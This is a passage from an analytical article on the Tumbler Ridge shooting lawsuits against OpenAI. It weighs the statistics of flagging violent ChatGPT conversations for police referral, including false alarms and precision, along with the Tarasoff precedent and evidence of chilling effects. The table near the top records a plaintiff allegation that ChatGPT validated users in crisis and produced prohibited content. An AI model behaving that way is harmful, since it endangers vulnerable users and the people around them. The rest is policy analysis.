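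| The second account | The user opened one, and OpenAI found it after the shooting | OpenAI negligently resupplied ChatGPT to someone it had banned for violent misuse |
| ChatGPT's replies | No answer on the merits by late September | ChatGPT validated users in crisis and produced prohibited content |
| The decision not to call | Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for it | One call to the police could have prevented the deaths |

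The main factual dispute is over what OpenAI's staff advised. One family claims, based on a Wall Street Journal article, that they recommended contacting the police, according to The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). In Mother Jones's (2026) milder account, staff debated whether to notify the police, and leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold. The Associated Press (2026) also reports that OpenAI admitted it considered alerting them. A staff debate would be weaker evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger than a recommendation that its leaders overruled.

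OpenAI has not denied these allegations one by one, and no court has tested them. In September it asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Its statement on the province's suit expressed sympathy and a commitment to safety but did not address the specific claims (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

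The province relies partly on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist may have a duty to protect someone a patient threatens. Sharma notes that no court has extended this duty to an AI company. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge such threats, whereas an OpenAI reviewer has only text from a stranger. The patient in *Tarasoff* also had a particular victim in mind, but a ChatGPT user may name no one.

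The province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, and then did so carelessly. If courts accept this argument, a company that monitors its users could be liable for missing a threat when a company that doesn't monitor them would not be. That would give AI companies a reason to promise or do less monitoring.

On 3 December 2026 a judge ordered the release of the user's conversations with ChatGPT, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted them sealed, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on stored communications. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the release date as 8 December. The conversations should show how alarming they were, but readers will judge them knowing what the user went on to do. Readers also won't see similar conversations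 from people who never hurt anyone, so they can't tell how many harmless users OpenAI would have reported to the police at the same threshold.

### A filter that is wrong about one user in 10,000

In September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Nearly all of them are harmless, so a filter that wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000 each week would flag about 120,000 harmless people a week. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, the reviews would take 20,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 500 people. Few of the detectors described earlier have a false-alarm rate this low.

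Nobody knows how many users are planning an attack. Suppose it is 100 in a given week, and the filter catches 90 of them. Then about one flag in 1,300 points to a real threat. Suppose also that the reviewers recognise 80% of the real threats among the flagged users and wrongly pass on 1% of the harmless ones. They would refer 72 dangerous people and 1,200 harmless ones to the police, a precision of just under 6%.

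Many people write about violence for good reasons, such as writing fiction, asking about the news, studying history or describing something that was done to them. As with benign triggers in computer security, the software may correctly classify such a conversation as being about violence without detecting why the person is having it.

### What a count of 200 referrals can show

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about 15 a week, or one a week for every 80 million weekly users. The filter and reviewers in the invented example above would make more than 80 times as many. Either OpenAI's checks are much stricter than those in the example, or far fewer of its users look dangerous than the example assumes.

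The number alone cannot show whether the threshold is a good one. Both of these invented cases produce exactly 200 referrals in a quarter.

| | Few threats, accurate referrals | Many threats, inaccurate referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats among users | 220 | 2,000 |
| Real threats referred | 180 | 20 |
| Harmless people referred | 20 | 180 |
| Precision | 90% | 10% |
| Share of threats missed | 18% | 99% |

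To tell them apart, someone would have to know what the police found after each referral and how many dangerous users OpenAI never referred. A count of flags would also help, by showing how much the reviewers filter out. If the software produced 120,000 false flags a week, 200 referrals in a quarter would be about one for every 7,800 false flags. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figures for arrests, charges, the countries involved or earlier quarters. Without the earlier figures, we can't tell whether referrals rose after the shooting.

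OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as evidence. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer was released with an electronic bracelet on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so his detention began around 20 June. OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter began, which means it is probably not one of the 200.

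The farmer's lawyer denies the accusation and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but if the accusation is false, an innocent man lost nearly two months of freedom. An arrest doesn't show whether an accusation is true, so counting every arrest as a confirmed threat would overstate precision.

OpenAI does publish counts of some other reports. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, it sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to a US clearing house between January and June 2026, roughly 300 times its rate of referrals for violence. American law requires companies to report apparent images of child sexual abuse. Software can compare an image with a database of known ones, but no comparable database exists of what people write before they kill someone.

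OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it closes. The number of missed threats will be the hardest figure to get, since OpenAI learned of the Tumbler Ridge user's second account from the news. It could estimate this number by asking police forces for the names of known attackers and checking whether they had accounts, though this would miss anyone who used a false name. Having independent experts read a random sample of cases that reviewers dismissed would also help.

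### Why comparing more data produces more chance matches

Suspicious patterns also arise by chance, and more often as a monitor collects more data on each person. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) studies systems that check everyone against a long list of suspicious attributes, such as places visited or payments made, and flag anyone who matches enough of them. In the main example, the list has 1,000 attributes, an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, and the threshold is 15 matches.

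The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is 0.005^15, or about 3 in 10^35. This makes a false alarm seem impossible. But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15. An innocent person matches five attributes on average, since 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. The number of matches approximately follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare events. Summing that formula over all numbers of matches from 15 upwards gives

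P(at least 15 matches) = Σ e^(−5) 5^j / j! ≈ 0.000226

In a city of a million innocent people, the system therefore flags about 226. Among 1.2 billion people it would flag about 271,000.

If the system compares 2,000 attributes but keeps the threshold at 15, an innocent person matches ten of them on average. The chance of a false alarm rises to about 8.3%, and the system flags roughly 83,000 people in the same city.

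Pollanen's calculation assumes that each attribute either matches or does not, and that a match on one does not make a match on another more likely. It also assumes that every attribute has the same small chance of matching, although Pollanen shows that the chances can differ as long as all of them are small. Finally, it assumes that the threshold is fixed in advance, that everyone is innocent, and that one person's matches do not depend on another's.

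Real people are not independent in this way, because a large gathering can make thousands of them match the same attribute at once. If each person's chance of a false alarm stays the same, this dependence would make at least one false alarm less likely. The average number of false alarms would not change, but they would come in clusters, so the system would have more periods without any. Pollanen argues instead that dependence would make at least one false alarm even more likely.

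Pollanen also concludes that beyond a certain scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure. The formula does not support this when attributes are independent. When the number of attributes doubles to 2,000, raising the threshold from 15 to 24 cuts false alarms to about 120 in a million, and raising it to 30 cuts them to less than one in a million. However, a threshold of 30 misses any real attacker who matches fewer than 30 attributes. The number of missed attackers can't be calculated from the analysis because it assumes that everyone is innocent. Pollanen's conclusion is more justified when attributes overlap. Someone who visits one flagged street often visits the next one too, so 30 matches may provide little more information than a few.

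ChatGPT's monitoring software interprets what people write rather than just counting matches, so these numbers do not apply to it directly. But OpenAI says that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. Someone who writes more gives the software more chances to find an accidental pattern. In Pollanen's example, a person with ten expected matches instead of five is about 370 times as likely to set off a false alarm. Unless the threshold is adjusted for how much people write, a crime novelist or a lonely person who confides in ChatGPT every night could face a much higher risk of a false alarm than the average user.

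### Would more referrals save lives?

Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for a lower threshold. Eight people died there after OpenAI decided against a referral to the police that it says it would make now. If the police had known about the conversations, they could have visited the user, checked whether there were guns in the house or contacted mental health services. They could also have combined the conversations with information about her that OpenAI did not have.

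Nobody can be sure that the police would have stopped the Tumbler Ridge shooter. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that a coroner's inquest will examine how she got the weapons, whether mental health care was available, whether state systems failed and what part AI played. In the *Tarasoff* case, the therapist told the campus police about the threat. They detained the patient briefly, judged him rational and let him go, and he later killed the woman he had spoken about.

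Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how many more harmless people it would refer to the police for each real attacker. Suppose police prevent half of the attacks they are warned about, and each attack would have killed eight people. If one extra referral in 1,000 concerns a real attack, 1,000 police visits save four lives, or one for every 250 visits. If only one in a million does, it takes 250,000 visits to save a life. Many people would accept 250 visits per life saved, but 250,000 would take up police time that could probably save more lives elsewhere. Some police visits to people in a mental health crisis also end in violence.

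The threshold could be lower if the response were milder. OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents if it detects acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that would let adults name someone to contact if they seem to need support. Both mainly help users who may be a danger to themselves. For users who may be a danger to others, a local mental health team might be able to make first contact, which would do less harm to someone who poses no threat than a visit by armed officers. Even without such a change, the lawsuits could lead OpenAI to make more referrals, because a company that fears liability for missed threats has reason to report defensively, as American banks do.

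### Does surveillance deter lawful reading and speech?

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) calls automatic reporting of violent conversations "more complicated than it sounds". One complication is that a person troubled by violent thoughts may not ask for help if asking could bring the police. A count of false alarms would not include this harm, because the people affected never set off an alert.

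The best-known evidence that surveillance deters lawful behaviour comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed how much internet data the US National Security Agency collected. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the leaks. Views had been rising, but then dropped suddenly, by 20% to 30% depending on the calculation, and continued to decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop.

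The timing fits a deterrent effect, but the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 offers another explanation. It led many people to read about terrorism, and their interest would have faded by the summer even without the leaks. The comparison articles cannot rule this out, because the bombing did not affect interest in them in the same way. With only 48 articles, a few heavily read ones can dominate the total. The public page-view figures at the time also left out mobile readers, whose numbers were growing, although this should have affected all subjects to some degree.

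A drop in reading also doesn't show how much people lost. Some may have found the same information elsewhere, and reading about car bombs out of idle curiosity may matter less than asking about one's own violent thoughts.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked for the same effect in Google searches, using 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate each term by how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government and how embarrassing it would be if others found out. After the leaks, searches fell for terms rated likely to cause trouble and, outside the United States, for personally sensitive terms too. This is stronger evidence than the Wikipedia study because it covers more terms and countries, but it also depends on a single event. Sören Preibusch, in contrast, found that the leaks only briefly increased people's interest in protecting their privacy.

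In an experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some people that the government might be monitoring them online. They became less willing to express an opinion that they thought most others opposed. The effect was strongest among people who considered the monitoring justified. But the experiment measured what people said they would do, and it concerned political opinions rather than private requests for help.

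The closest evidence on seeking help comes from the laws that followed *Tarasoff*. Some American states required therapists to warn potential victims, while others only allowed them to or had no rule. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates as states adopted these laws at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have avoided therapy or hidden their violent thoughts, and therapists may have avoided the subject or turned away dangerous patients. The study could not observe these responses directly, and its comparison between states may not fully account for other causes of changes in homicide rates.

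ChatGPT users may respond less than therapy patients did, because many do not know that anyone might read their conversations, though publicity about the lawsuits will make more of them aware of this. OpenAI could check whether the share of conversations about distress or violent thoughts fell more in Canada after February 2026 than in countries where the shooting got less attention. It could not tell from a fall alone whether people had found help elsewhere or stopped looking for it.
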